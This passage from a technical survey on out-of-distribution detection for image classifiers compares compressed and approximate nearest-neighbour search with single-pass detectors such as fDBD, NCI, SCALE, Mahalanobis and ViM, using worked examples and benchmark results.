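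PCA can hurt OOD detection because it keeps the directions in which the ID data vary most. An OOD input may differ from the training data mainly in the directions that PCA discards, and ViM uses the discarded part of the feature vector as evidence that an input is OOD. We can preserve some of this evidence by not rescaling the vectors to unit length after the projection. If a unit-length OOD vector loses half of its squared length, its new length is about 0.71, so it lies at least 0.29 from any training vector that kept its full length of 1. Rescaling would remove this difference in length.

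Product quantisation compresses vectors much more. It works as follows.

1. Split each vector into M equal pieces.
2. For each of the M positions, run k-means clustering on the corresponding pieces of the training vectors to find K typical pieces, and store them in a codebook.
3. Replace each piece of every stored vector with the number of the closest typical piece.

A compressed vector takes M × log₂(K) bits, where M is the number of pieces the vector is split into and K is the number of entries in each piece's codebook. If we split a 2,048-number vector into 256 pieces of eight numbers and use K = 256, each piece takes 8 bits, or 1 byte. The vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 256, a factor of 32. The codebooks are stored once for the whole bank and add 256 × 2,048 × 4 bytes, or 2.1 MB.

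At search time, the query stays uncompressed. The program calculates the squared distance from each piece of the query to each of the 256 typical pieces at that position and stores the results in a table. It can then find the distance to any stored vector by looking up and adding 256 numbers instead of doing 2,048 multiply-adds.

The following table compares the memory needed for the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50.

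| Bank | Vectors | Bytes per vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 32 bits | 1,281,167 | 8,192 | 10.5 GB |
| Full, 16 bits | 1,281,167 | 4,096 | 5.2 GB |
| Full, 8 bits | 1,281,167 | 2,048 | 2.6 GB |
| Full, PCA to 256 numbers | 1,281,167 | 1,024 | 1.3 GB |
| Full, product quantisation | 1,281,167 | 256 | 330 MB |
| Random 1%, 32 bits | 12,812 | 8,192 | 105 MB |
| Random 1%, 16 bits | 12,812 | 4,096 | 52 MB |
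| Class means, 32 bits | 1,000 | 8,192 | 8.2 MB |

Even with product quantisation, the full bank is three times the size of an uncompressed 1% sample. Compression is therefore most useful when tests show that the detector needs a large bank. The methods can also be combined. Douze and colleagues describe an index of 1.5 trillion vectors that uses PCA to reduce each vector from 144 numbers to 72 and then stores each number in 6 bits, or 54 bytes per vector.

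Unlike rounding to 16 bits, product quantisation can noticeably change the distances. The errors matter most for ID inputs, whose true distances are small. Roth and colleagues combined product quantisation with inverted lists, a method described below, to search PatchCore's full bank. Image-level AUROC fell from 99.1% to 98.0%, and the search was still slower than one using the 1% coreset, which reached 99.0%. The test doesn't show which of the two techniques lowered the AUROC, but it suggests that discarding redundant vectors is safer than compressing every vector.

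One remedy is to find a shortlist with the compressed vectors and then recalculate the distances with the original vectors, which have to remain available, perhaps on a slower disk. With k = 1,000, the shortlist must contain well over 1,000 vectors of 8 KB each, so this method also works better with a small k.

### Examine only part of the bank

An approximate index organises the stored vectors in advance so that the search compares each query with only a few of them. The usual measure of its accuracy is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that it finds. The two main types of index are inverted lists and graphs.

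Inverted lists divide the bank into clusters.

1. During setup, use k-means to find a set of cluster centres, and put each stored vector in the list of its nearest centre.
2. For each query, calculate the distance to every centre and pick the closest few.
3. Compare the query with the vectors in those lists only, and return the k nearest.

With L lists of equal size, of which the search visits P, the number of distances is

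L + P × n / L

The number of distances computed per query is smallest when L = √(P × n), where n is the number of vectors in the bank, L is the number of lists they are divided into, and P is the number of lists visited. For the full ImageNet bank and P = 10, the best L is about 3,580, and a query needs about 7,160 distances instead of 1.28 million. Visiting more lists raises recall but takes longer. Douze and colleagues call the formula a rough approximation because lists differ in size and because a search with more lists must visit more of them to stay equally accurate.

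The other common index is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*. It links each vector to a limited number of others, mostly close ones, and arranges the links in layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random selection of the vectors in the layer below. If each layer held a sixteenth of the vectors in the one beneath it, the ImageNet bank would have layers of about 1.28 million, 80,000, 5,000, 300 and 20 vectors. Links in the upper layers are longer, so the search covers most of the distance to the query in a few steps.

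1. Start from a fixed vector in the top layer.
2. Move to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and repeat until no linked vector is closer than the current one.
3. Go down one layer, start from the same vector, and repeat step 2 until the search reaches the bottom layer.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the closest vectors found so far, up to a chosen number called ef. Repeatedly take the closest one whose links the search has not yet followed, and check the vectors linked to it.
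5. Stop when the closest remaining candidate is farther from the query than the worst vector on the full list. Return the k nearest.

A larger ef improves recall but slows the search. It must be at least k, which is another reason to prefer k = 10 to k = 1,000. The links also use memory, but relatively little when the vectors are long. At 4 bytes each, 64 links add 256 bytes to an 8,192-byte vector.

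Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used HNSW to search 1.28 million ImageNet feature vectors on a laptop CPU. Each vector had 768 numbers and came from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The search took about 3 ms per image, compared with 50 ms to compute the features. An exact search would have to read all 3.9 GB of vectors, which takes about 50 ms on the desktop CPU considered earlier. The index made the search faster but did not save memory. The system needed about 8 GB, including extra statistics for each stored image.

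Random sampling is usually a better choice than an index over the full bank. In the example above, inverted lists reduced the search to 7,160 distances per query but kept all 10.5 GB in memory. An exact search of the 1% sample computes 12,812 distances but needs only 105 MB. Douze and colleagues suggest using an index for sets of more than about 10,000 vectors, so the 1% sample is barely large enough to need one. If the bank has to stay large, they recommend graphs for up to about a million vectors when memory is plentiful. Inverted lists are better when the vectors must be compressed to fit in memory.

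### Why unfamiliar queries are harder

Most published speeds for approximate indexes were measured on queries that resemble the stored vectors. Douze and colleagues, for example, draw queries and stored vectors from the same distribution and say that they do not address OOD data. An OOD detector will receive some queries that are far from everything in the bank, and several studies show that indexes perform poorly on such queries.

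Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *OOD-DiskANN*, compared in-distribution and OOD queries on several datasets. To reach the same recall, OOD queries took at least ten times as long with HNSW, DiskANN (another graph index) and inverted lists. *RoarGraph* (2024) explains that OOD queries are slower because indexes rely on a query's nearest neighbours being close to each other, and an OOD query's neighbours can be scattered. They then fall into many inverted lists. In a graph, the search may reach one of them and find no link that leads to the rest.

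*Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) supports this explanation. Its HNSW searches, with a list of 100 candidates, reached the right area for most queries but often found only some of the true neighbours. Graphs still seem to handle OOD queries better than the alternatives, since *ParlayANN* (2023) reports a "clear inability" of inverted lists and hashing to answer them.

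In much of this research, an OOD query is a text description used to search a collection of images. Text and image vectors can differ systematically, so the results may not apply when the queries are photographs of unknown objects processed by the same network as the stored images. The studies also measure how many true neighbours the search finds, but a k-NN detector needs only the distance to the k-th neighbour.

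Missing some neighbours may do little harm to OOD detection. When an index misses a true neighbour, a more distant vector takes its place, so the k-th distance can only be too large. This error pushes an OOD input's score in the right direction but can cause a false alarm on an ID input, so recall matters more for ID inputs. Kazanskii and Kasianov noticed small effects of this kind. The share of inputs that their method accepted sometimes fell as the distance limit rose, which should never happen, and they attribute this to approximate search and rounding.

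This argument applies only if the index calculates distances from the original vectors. Compression can make distances too large or too small, and a distance that is too small can make an OOD input look in-distribution. *Effective and General Distance Computation for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) found that some learned methods for correcting approximate distances became less accurate on OOD queries. Retraining the correction with about 100 such queries largely solved the problem. Jaiswal and colleagues used a sample of OOD queries to build the index, which cut the average search time by up to 40%. Both methods need sample OOD queries in advance, so neither suits a detector whose future OOD inputs are unknown.

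An HNSW search stops when it runs out of promising candidates, which may take longer for an OOD input, so a system with a strict deadline should time ID and OOD inputs separately. The builder should also check what the index returns when it finds fewer than k vectors, which can happen if the visited inverted lists are short. The detector should treat the missing distances as very large, not zero.

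### Set the threshold again after every change

All these changes can alter the distances, so the old threshold may no longer accept 95% of ID inputs. The earlier two-feature example shows how badly the old threshold can fail. Its detector used six stored vectors, k = 2 and a distance limit of 0.206. R is the class A input with raw features (56, 33), and Q is the OOD input. Suppose we remove A2 and B2 to save memory.

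| Bank and k | Distance for R (ID) | Distance for Q (OOD) | Accepted with the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six vectors, k = 2 | 0.138 | 0.248 | R only |
| Four vectors, k = 2 | 0.248 | 0.358 | neither |
| Four vectors, k = 1 | 0.042 | 0.153 | both |

R is closer than Q in every row, so the smaller bank still separates them. The only problem is the threshold, which rejects an in-distribution input when k = 2 and accepts an OOD input when k = 1.

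If the bank is made smaller, keeping k/n constant keeps the typical distance similar, but the threshold still needs recalibrating. Distances from a smaller bank are noisier, so the distance that 95% of ID inputs fall within can move even if the average stays the same. An approximate index also needs a new threshold, which must be set using the same number of visited lists, or the same ef, as the final system.

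The threshold should again come from held-out ID inputs. Training images that random sampling left out of the bank are a poor substitute because the network was still trained on them.

More held-out inputs make the threshold more accurate. The true acceptance rate will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4% with 1,000 inputs, and between 94.6% and 95.4% with 10,000. Because FPR95 is measured at this threshold, small differences between two versions of the bank may come from the choice of held-out inputs, so both versions should use the same ones.

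## Single-pass alternatives and how they avoid the search

Searching a random 1% sample of the training data is fast, but the detector still stores those examples and compares every input with each of them. Single-pass detectors use a small summary of the training data instead.

The weight vectors of the network's final layer are one such summary, because training fits them to the features of the whole training set. For every prediction, the network already loads these vectors and multiplies the feature vector by them to produce the logits before a detector runs. Some detectors need little beyond those logits, while others also use means, covariances or important directions calculated once from the training features.

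### Distance to the decision boundaries

Liu and Qin's fDBD score measures how far a feature vector would have to move to change the classifier's prediction. They found that OOD features tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries than ID features.

Let a be the predicted class and c any other class. The exact distance from z to the region where the classifier predicts c has no simple formula, because c must score higher than every other class there, so the region can have up to C − 1 flat sides. Liu and Qin attribute the difficulty to the region being non-convex, but a region defined by such conditions is always convex. They derive a usable formula in three steps.

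1. Keep only the condition that c beats a, and drop the conditions on the other classes. The new region contains the original one, so it cannot be farther away.
2. The boundary of the new region is the flat surface where the two logits are equal, (w_a − w_c) · z + (b_a − b_c) = 0.
3. The distance from a point to a flat surface is the size of the left-hand side divided by the length of the vector that multiplies z. The left-hand side is the difference between the two logits, so the distance is

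D_c = (f_a − f_c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖

D_c is a lower bound on the true distance, and it is exact for the nearest boundary. A feature vector that moves straight to the nearest surface crosses none of the others, so when it arrives, c ties with a and no other class scores higher. In tests, D_c differed by less than 1.5% from the distance found by iterative search.

fDBD averages D_c over all the other classes and divides by the distance from z to μ, the mean of the training features:

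S = average of D_c / ‖z − μ‖

Suppose that a network has two features and three classes, with training mean μ = (3, 1).

| Class | Weights w | Offset b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 6 |

The difference between the weights of classes 1 and 2 has length 5, and the difference between the weights of classes 1 and 3 has length 3. The detector receives an ID input G with features (6, 1) and an OOD input H with features (11, 7). The classifier assigns both to class 1.

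| | G (ID) | H (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 11, −3, −1 | 15, 10, −12 |
| D for class 2 | 14 / 5 = 2.8 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
| D for class 3 | 12 / 3 = 4 | 27 / 3 = 9 |
| Average | 3.4 | 5 |
| Distance from μ | 3 | 10 |
| fDBD score | 1.13 | 0.50 |

H also shows why D_c is only a lower bound. If H moved 9 units straight towards class 3, it would reach (2, 7), where class 2 has the largest logit. The nearest point of class 3's region is (2, 1.5), which is 10.5 units away.

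Without the division, H would wrongly look more in-distribution than G. The energy score also ranks them wrongly, at 15.0 for H and 11.0 for G. Liu and Qin noticed that features far from the training mean tend to be far from the boundaries too, whether they are ID or OOD, so fDBD divides by the distance from the mean to compare inputs at a similar distance. On ImageNet, that distance was nearly useless as a score of its own, with an AUROC between 42% and 59%, but dividing by it raised fDBD's AUROC on every OOD set, for example from 87% to 92% on textures.

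Liu and Qin also offer a proof that ID features lie farther from the boundaries than OOD features at the same distance from the mean. The proof models each class as a cloud that spreads equally in every direction with standard deviation σ, and counts a feature vector as ID if it lies within 2σ of a class mean. This definition works in two or three dimensions, but with 512 features a typical member of the class lies about √512 ≈ 23 standard deviations from its mean, so almost no real ID input would count as ID. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof.

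fDBD needs very little arithmetic per input. The logits already exist, and the lengths ‖w_a − w_c‖ depend only on the classifier, so an implementation can calculate all 499,500 for ImageNet during setup. Each input then takes about 3,000 operations on the logits and 6,000 to find the distance from the mean, compared with 4.1 million for the final layer. With C classes and d features, fDBD's operation count per input grows in proportion to C + d. The method has no settings to tune, but calculating the training mean requires access to the training features.

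### Alignment with the class weights

NCI, another detector from Liu and Qin, uses only the weights of the predicted class. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern first reported in 2020 in classifiers trained well past zero training error.

1. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean μ, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. With three classes, the angle between any two is 120 degrees. With 1,000 classes, it is barely more than 90 degrees.
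3. Each class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, again measured from μ.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The first and third changes together explain NCI. If z is close to its class mean, z − μ points in nearly the same direction as the class mean minus μ, which is also the direction of the weight vector w_a. The network was not trained on OOD inputs, so training has not aligned their features with any weight vector. Subtracting μ is necessary because the alignment holds only for directions measured from the overall mean.

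NCI's main term, which Liu and Qin call pScore, is the cosine of the angle between w_a and z − μ, multiplied by the length of w_a:

pScore = w_a · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

In the three-class example, G − μ = (3, 0) and H − μ = (8, 6). G scores 6 / 3 = 2 and H scores 10 / 10 = 1, so pScore ranks them correctly. The numerator equals f_a − b_a − w_a · μ, where b_a and w_a · μ are constant for each class. A program can therefore store their sum for each class and subtract it from the logit f_a, which leaves only the distance from the mean to calculate.

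Ordinary networks stop training before the collapse is complete. Liu and Qin argue that a partial collapse is enough, and they found that ID features were already better aligned than OOD features early in the training of a CIFAR-10 network. The classes form looser clusters in an ImageNet ResNet-50, where pScore alone is weaker. NCI therefore adds a second term, based on the sum of the absolute values of the features:

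S = pScore + α‖z‖₁

This term raises the score of long feature vectors. The reasoning is that well-separated class means have to lie some distance from the origin, while nothing pushes OOD features outwards. Liu and Qin choose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD inputs. The choice of α can reverse the order of two scores. With α = 0.01, G scores 2.07 and H scores 1.18, but with α = 0.1, G scores 2.7 and H scores 2.8.

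H is an unusual OOD input because its feature vector is long, but such inputs exist. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that the evidence for shorter OOD features comes mostly from simple, heavily trained networks, and they find that the pattern does not hold in general. Where it does hold, using feature length can also help other detectors. Liu and Qin added the same length term to a k-NN detector, which normally discards length, and raised its average AUROC on ImageNet from 82% to 86%.

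### Reshaping the features before the energy score

ReAct, ASH and SCALE keep the energy score but change the features that go into it. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 have fairly uniform average values for ID inputs. For OOD inputs, a few features tend to be much larger than the rest, which can produce a large logit and therefore a high energy score.

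As a small example, suppose the predicted class gives every feature a weight of 1, there are no offsets, and the other logits are too small to matter. The negative energy is then the sum of the features. An ID input has the features (1, 1, 2, 3, 3) and an OOD input has (0, 0, 1, 2, 7). Both add up to 10, so energy cannot separate them. The table below shows what each method does with these inputs. ReAct limits features to 3, and the other methods treat the two largest features as the top ones.

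| Method | Change to the features | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | none | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | lower anything above 3 to 3 | 10 | 6 |
| ASH-P | set all but the top two to zero | 6 | 9 |
| ASH-B | prune as in ASH-P, then share the original total equally between the top two | 10 | 10 |
| ASH-S | prune as in ASH-P, then multiply by exp(original total / remaining total) | 31.8 | 27.3 |
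| SCALE | multiply all five features by the ASH-S factor, without pruning | 52.9 | 30.4 |

ASH-S and SCALE separate the inputs because they multiply by a smaller factor when a few very large features make up most of an input's total. The ID input's top two features sum to 6 out of a total of 10, so its factor is exp(10/6) = 5.3. The OOD input's top two sum to 9 out of 10, so its factor is exp(10/9) = 3.0.

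ASH-P and ASH-B do badly in this example because all the weights are equal, so only the total matters. In a real classifier, each class gives different weights to different features, and pruning also changes which weights contribute. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced the three versions of ASH in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found that pruning alone lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from 58% to 50%.

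ReAct needs one stored number, the clipping level. Sun, Guo and Li set it at the 90th percentile of the activations for ID data, which was 1.00 for their ResNet-50. A level that is too low removes useful information, and clipping at the 65th percentile gave a worse FPR95 than not clipping. ASH stores no training statistics because it finds its cut-off from each input's own features, but someone still has to choose the percentage of features to remove. On ImageNet, ASH-B worked best when it removed 65% and ASH-S when it removed 90%.

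Changing the features can also change the predicted label. With ReAct, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this by taking the label from the original features and using the altered ones only for the OOD score. It then has to run the final layer twice, and the second run takes 4.1 million operations, or 0.05% of a forward pass. ASH needs this second run unless the altered features also supply the label, and it always has to find a cut-off for each input, although Djurisic and colleagues describe it as adding no computation.

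*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE, which multiplies every feature by the same factor r. Each new logit is r(f_c − b_c) + b_c, where f_c is the old logit and b_c is the class's offset, so SCALE does not need the second run. Only the offsets can change the order of the classes, which explains why SCALE keeps the classifier's accuracy, while ReAct loses some.

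These methods also work with other scores. Liu and Qin combined fDBD with each of the three, applying the same change to the training mean as to the input's features, and detection improved each time.

### Class means and a shared covariance

The distance to the nearest class mean treats every direction in feature space alike. Features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a deviation that is normal in one direction may be very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. During setup, the builder calculates the mean μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around their class means. Müller and Hein give the squared distance to class c as

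M_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The score is the negative of the smallest M_c. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 counts as 2² / 4 = 1 in the first feature and 2² / 0.25 = 16 in the second.

The method can work poorly when the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. With fewer training examples than features, Σ has no inverse. Even with more examples, Σ may be ill-conditioned, so that small errors in it cause large errors in its inverse. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the matrix for this reason. They compare an input with the class means at every layer of the network to get one number per layer, then compare this sequence of numbers with the average sequence for the training data.

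### Computing the Mahalanobis distance quickly

The Mahalanobis distance has a reputation for being slow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, call its class-by-class calculation costly, and Liu and Qin give its arithmetic as proportional to C × d². Both descriptions fit a program that applies the formula separately to each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ takes d² multiply-adds, and with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features the total is

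1,000 × 2,048² = 4.2 billion multiply-adds

That is about as much arithmetic as the ResNet-50's whole forward pass. But most of it is unnecessary, because the same matrix applies to every class. The builder can find a matrix A for which Σ⁻¹ = AᵀA, and the distance then becomes

M_c = ‖Az − Aμ_c‖²

This is an ordinary squared distance between transformed vectors. The transformed class means, Aμ_c, do not depend on the input, so the builder can calculate them during setup. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, A multiplies the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 2. A deviation of 2 in each feature becomes 1 in the first and 4 in the second, and their squares are again 1 and 16.

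For each input, the program transforms the feature vector once and then measures 1,000 ordinary distances:

2,048² + 1,000 × 2,048 = 4.2 million + 2.0 million = 6.2 million multiply-adds

The scores are the same apart from rounding, but computing them takes about 670 times less arithmetic. The calculation now takes 0.15% of a forward pass and uses each stored number once.

This shows that the Mahalanobis distance need not be slow to compute, but it does not establish why the Mahalanobis detector was so slow in the ImageNet test of Sun, Ming and colleagues.

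The shortcut requires a single covariance matrix. SSD+ uses a separate one for each cluster, so it must transform the input once per cluster.

### Why unit length helps here too

Using one covariance matrix for all classes assumes that every class has the same spread, and the method works best if each class is also normally distributed. In many dimensions, vectors from a normal distribution all have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the 1,024-dimensional feature vectors of SwinV2, an image classifier, and found that the lengths varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them.

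Feature length strongly influenced the score. Short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted OOD inputs with short features. Images of a single flat colour are an extreme case. They look nothing like the training data, but the detector often accepted them because they activate the network weakly, which makes their features short.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, as the k-NN detector does, before calculating the means, the covariance and the distances. This normalization adds a few thousand operations per input.

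Müller and Hein tested whether scaling makes the assumptions more realistic by measuring how much the spread of each class differs from the shared spread, where 0 means they are identical. Scaling lowered this difference from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. It did not change the already low value of 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation.

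They also looked at which classes the ID images wrongly rejected by the SwinV2 detector came from. If the covariance suited all 1,000 classes equally, rejections would be equally likely in every class. The detector's 2,500 rejections among the 50,000 test images would then be expected to cover about 918 classes, with the rest missed by chance. They covered 634 classes before scaling and 728 after it, so scaling closed roughly a third of the gap.

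These checks also suggest that scaling will help little when feature lengths barely vary, which a builder can check beforehand by plotting the lengths of the training features by class. Mahalanobis++ failed to improve on the plain distance for three of the 44 ImageNet networks in the study, and two of those three had been trained with the same augmentation and regularisation recipe as the transformer above.

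A different modification, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more normal distribution to the whole training set, without labels, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to the nearest class. This removes whatever makes an input unusual for the training set in general and leaves what makes it unusual for its class. The modification is intended for near-OOD inputs and needs a second covariance matrix and another 4.2 million multiply-adds.

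### Adding what the logits miss

A ResNet-50's 1,000 final-layer weight vectors span at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions in feature space. A feature vector can therefore change in at least 1,048 directions without affecting any logit, or any score based only on logits, such as energy or MSP.

ViM adds this kind of information to the energy score. Its setup has four steps.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to a point o where every logit is zero.
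2. Find the D directions in which the training features extend furthest from o. Wang, Li and colleagues use D = 1,000 when there are more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise.
3. Store the remaining d − D directions as the columns of a matrix R.
4. Calculate a constant α, the average of the largest logit over a sample of training images divided by the average residual. The residual is the length of the part of z − o that lies in the stored directions, ‖Rᵀ(z − o)‖.

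For a new input, with the sign chosen so that a higher score means ID, the score is

S = −E − α‖Rᵀ(z − o)‖

where −E is the negative energy. ID features mostly lie in the D main directions, so their residuals are small. The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. Suppose that the largest logit averages 12 on the training images and the residual averages 3, so α = 4. Two inputs both have a negative energy of 12, but the first has a residual of 2.5 and the second a residual of 4. They score 12 − 10 = 2 and 12 − 16 = −4, although energy alone could not tell them apart.

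Wang, Li and colleagues also present the score in another form. They treat α times the residual as the logit of an extra "OOD" class and use that class's softmax probability, which gives the method its full name, virtual-logit matching. Both forms rank inputs in the same order.

For the ResNet-50, R has 2,048 × 1,048 entries, so computing the residual takes 2.1 million multiply-adds, about the same as the final layer. ViM's main weakness, which follows from its formula, is that it gains little when OOD inputs have small residuals. With one ImageNet network, the average residual was 8.16 for textures but 4.65 for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, and ViM improved much less on iNaturalist.

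### Measuring how much of the feature fits

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the main directions and ignore the remaining ones. If the columns of a matrix V are the main directions of the training features, NECO calculates

‖Vᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

The ratio is 1 if the whole feature vector lies in the main directions and 0 if none of it does. If there is only one main direction and z has a component of 3 along it and 4 at right angles, the ratio is 3/5 = 0.6. For the same directions and origin, a lower ratio always means the residual makes up more of the vector's length. NECO therefore uses similar information to ViM, but measures it relative to the vector's length. According to Liu and Qin, the full score multiplies the ratio by the largest logit.

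NECO extends neural collapse to OOD inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed that, as training continues, the average OOD feature vector becomes nearly perpendicular to the mean of every ID class. If individual OOD vectors do the same, little of their length will lie in the directions that the ID classes occupy. But they could instead point towards different classes and partly cancel out in the average, so the evidence for NECO has to come from its detection results.

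ClaFR, the method of Wang, Lu and colleagues, gets its directions from the classifier's weights instead of the training features. It applies singular value decomposition to the weight matrix, which produces perpendicular directions in feature space. Each has a singular value that measures how strongly the logits respond to a change in that direction. ClaFR keeps the directions with the largest singular values, enough to make up about 90% of the sum of all the singular values. If the columns of U are those directions, the score for a feature vector z of length 1 is ‖Uᵀz‖.

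ClaFR uses the same ratio as NECO but takes its directions from the classifier weights instead of the ID features. Neural collapse may explain why this can work, because the weight vectors come to point towards the class means and so should span roughly the same directions as the ID features. ClaFR needs no training data, which is useful when the data is private or no longer available. After retraining, the builder only has to decompose the new weights.

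Scaling feature vectors to unit length matters for ClaFR, but the paper is inconsistent about it. Wang, Lu and colleagues derive the projection score from the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of z outside the chosen directions, and treat the two as equivalent. They are equivalent only if all the feature vectors have the same length. Suppose one vector has length 5 and a projection of length 3, and another has length 10 and a projection of length 5. The second ranks higher by projection, but the first ranks higher by reconstruction error, because its error is 4 and the second's is 8.7. After scaling, the projections are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first ranks higher by both measures. The published algorithm calculates the scaled vector but uses the symbol for the unscaled one in its last line, so anyone who reimplements ClaFR should check that the scaling takes effect.

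### Storage, arithmetic and data requirements

The table below lists what each method requires for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, not counting the network itself. The ReAct and ASH figures assume a second run of the final layer, the Mahalanobis figure uses the fast calculation, and the NECO figure assumes 1,000 main directions. The counts exclude the work of finding an input's largest features, which ASH and SCALE both need.

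| Method | Stored numbers | Operations per input | Training data needed for setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | none | about 7,000 | none |
| NCI | about 3,000 | about 8,000 | mean feature vector |
| fDBD | 0.5 million | about 9,000 | mean feature vector |
| ReAct | 1 | 4.1 million | a percentile of the features |
| ASH | none | 4.1 million | none |
| ClaFR | up to 2.0 million | up to 4.1 million | none |
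| NECO | 2.0 million | 4.1 million | features |
| ViM | 2.1 million | 4.3 million | features |
| Mahalanobis | 6.2 million | 12.5 million | features and labels |
| k-NN, random 1% | 26 million | 52 million | 1% of the features |

Every method in the table adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of the forward pass, so arithmetic is a poor reason to prefer one over another. An inefficient implementation can easily matter more, as the class-by-class Mahalanobis calculation shows.

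Access to data can be a stricter limit. A team that downloads a trained network without its training set can use ASH, SCALE or ClaFR immediately, but not ViM or the Mahalanobis distance. The team still needs some ID inputs to set the threshold.

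## Which detectors catch more

A k-NN search is worth its extra memory and time only if it detects more OOD images than the single-pass methods. In published tests, it does on CIFAR-10 but usually not on ImageNet, and the result depends heavily on the network and the OOD images used.

### Results under shared conditions

Liu and Qin compared NCI with thirteen other detectors on two of OpenOOD's networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ran the newest detectors themselves and took the other results from OpenOOD. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 92.2% for k-NN, 90.5% for NCI and 86.0% for SCALE. On ImageNet the order was reversed, with 82.6% for k-NN, 88.6% for NCI and 90.3% for SCALE. The table below gives separate AUROC averages for near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

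| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| k-NN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| fDBD | 88.1% | 90.0% | 76.6% | 92.3% |
| NCI | 88.8% | 91.3% | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
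| SCALE | 82.2% | 87.9% | 81.4% | 96.2% |

On near-OOD inputs, k-NN is the best of these nine detectors on CIFAR-10 and the worst on ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods for OpenOOD v1.5 and found that none was best on every dataset. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the same data splits and also found SCALE strongest on ImageNet-1K, though not everywhere.

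Wang and Xiao also prove a result that explains why no score can be best on every test. Suppose one score ranks image x above image y, and another ranks y above x. If ID inputs look like x and OOD inputs look like y, the first score is perfect and the second is always wrong. Swapping the ID and OOD inputs reverses the result. A detector can therefore be better than another only for particular kinds of ID and OOD data.

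AUROC is the safer measure for this comparison. Wang and Xiao say the evaluation code they follow treats OOD inputs as positive, which changes the meaning of FPR95. Liu and Qin combine OpenOOD's results with their own, so their FPR95 figures may mix two definitions.

### What the averages hide

On ImageNet, k-NN reached an AUROC of 97.1% on textures but only 62.6% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set with 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet. MSP, the simplest score, reached 82.4% on textures and 72.1% on SSB-hard. k-NN beat MSP on only two of the five OOD sets, textures and OpenImage-O. Without textures, MSP would have the higher average, at 81.3% against 78.9%.

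The same dataset determines whether k-NN or energy performs better in the original k-NN paper by Sun and colleagues. The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, using the full feature bank.

| OOD set | k-NN | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.9% | 59.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 78.2% | 64.9% |
| Textures | 10.9% | 53.7% |
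| Average of the first three | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Average of all four | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The paper lists 54.7% as k-NN's average, slightly higher than the average of the four k-NN entries. Energy did better than k-NN on every set except textures, and its average AUROC was higher even with textures included (86.2% against 84.4%). k-NN's result on textures is also a weak reason to choose it over newer single-pass methods, because ViM, ASH, SCALE and NCI all reached between 96.6% and 98.0% on textures in Liu and Qin's table.

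A similar split appears with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 80.6% for k-NN and 73.1% for MSP with a DenseNet, but k-NN's lead comes from digits and textures. On house numbers, k-NN scored 94.2% and MSP 68.4%. On CIFAR-10 images, which show everyday objects much like those in CIFAR-100, k-NN scored 60.6% and MSP 74.1%. Someone who expects unfamiliar objects would reasonably prefer MSP here.

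### Why k-NN falls behind on ImageNet

One reason is that k-NN discards the length of the feature vector. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Liu and Qin found that NCI's length term alone had an AUROC of 68.8% on SSB-hard, better than k-NN's 62.6%. The benefit of adding that term to k-NN varied between OOD sets:

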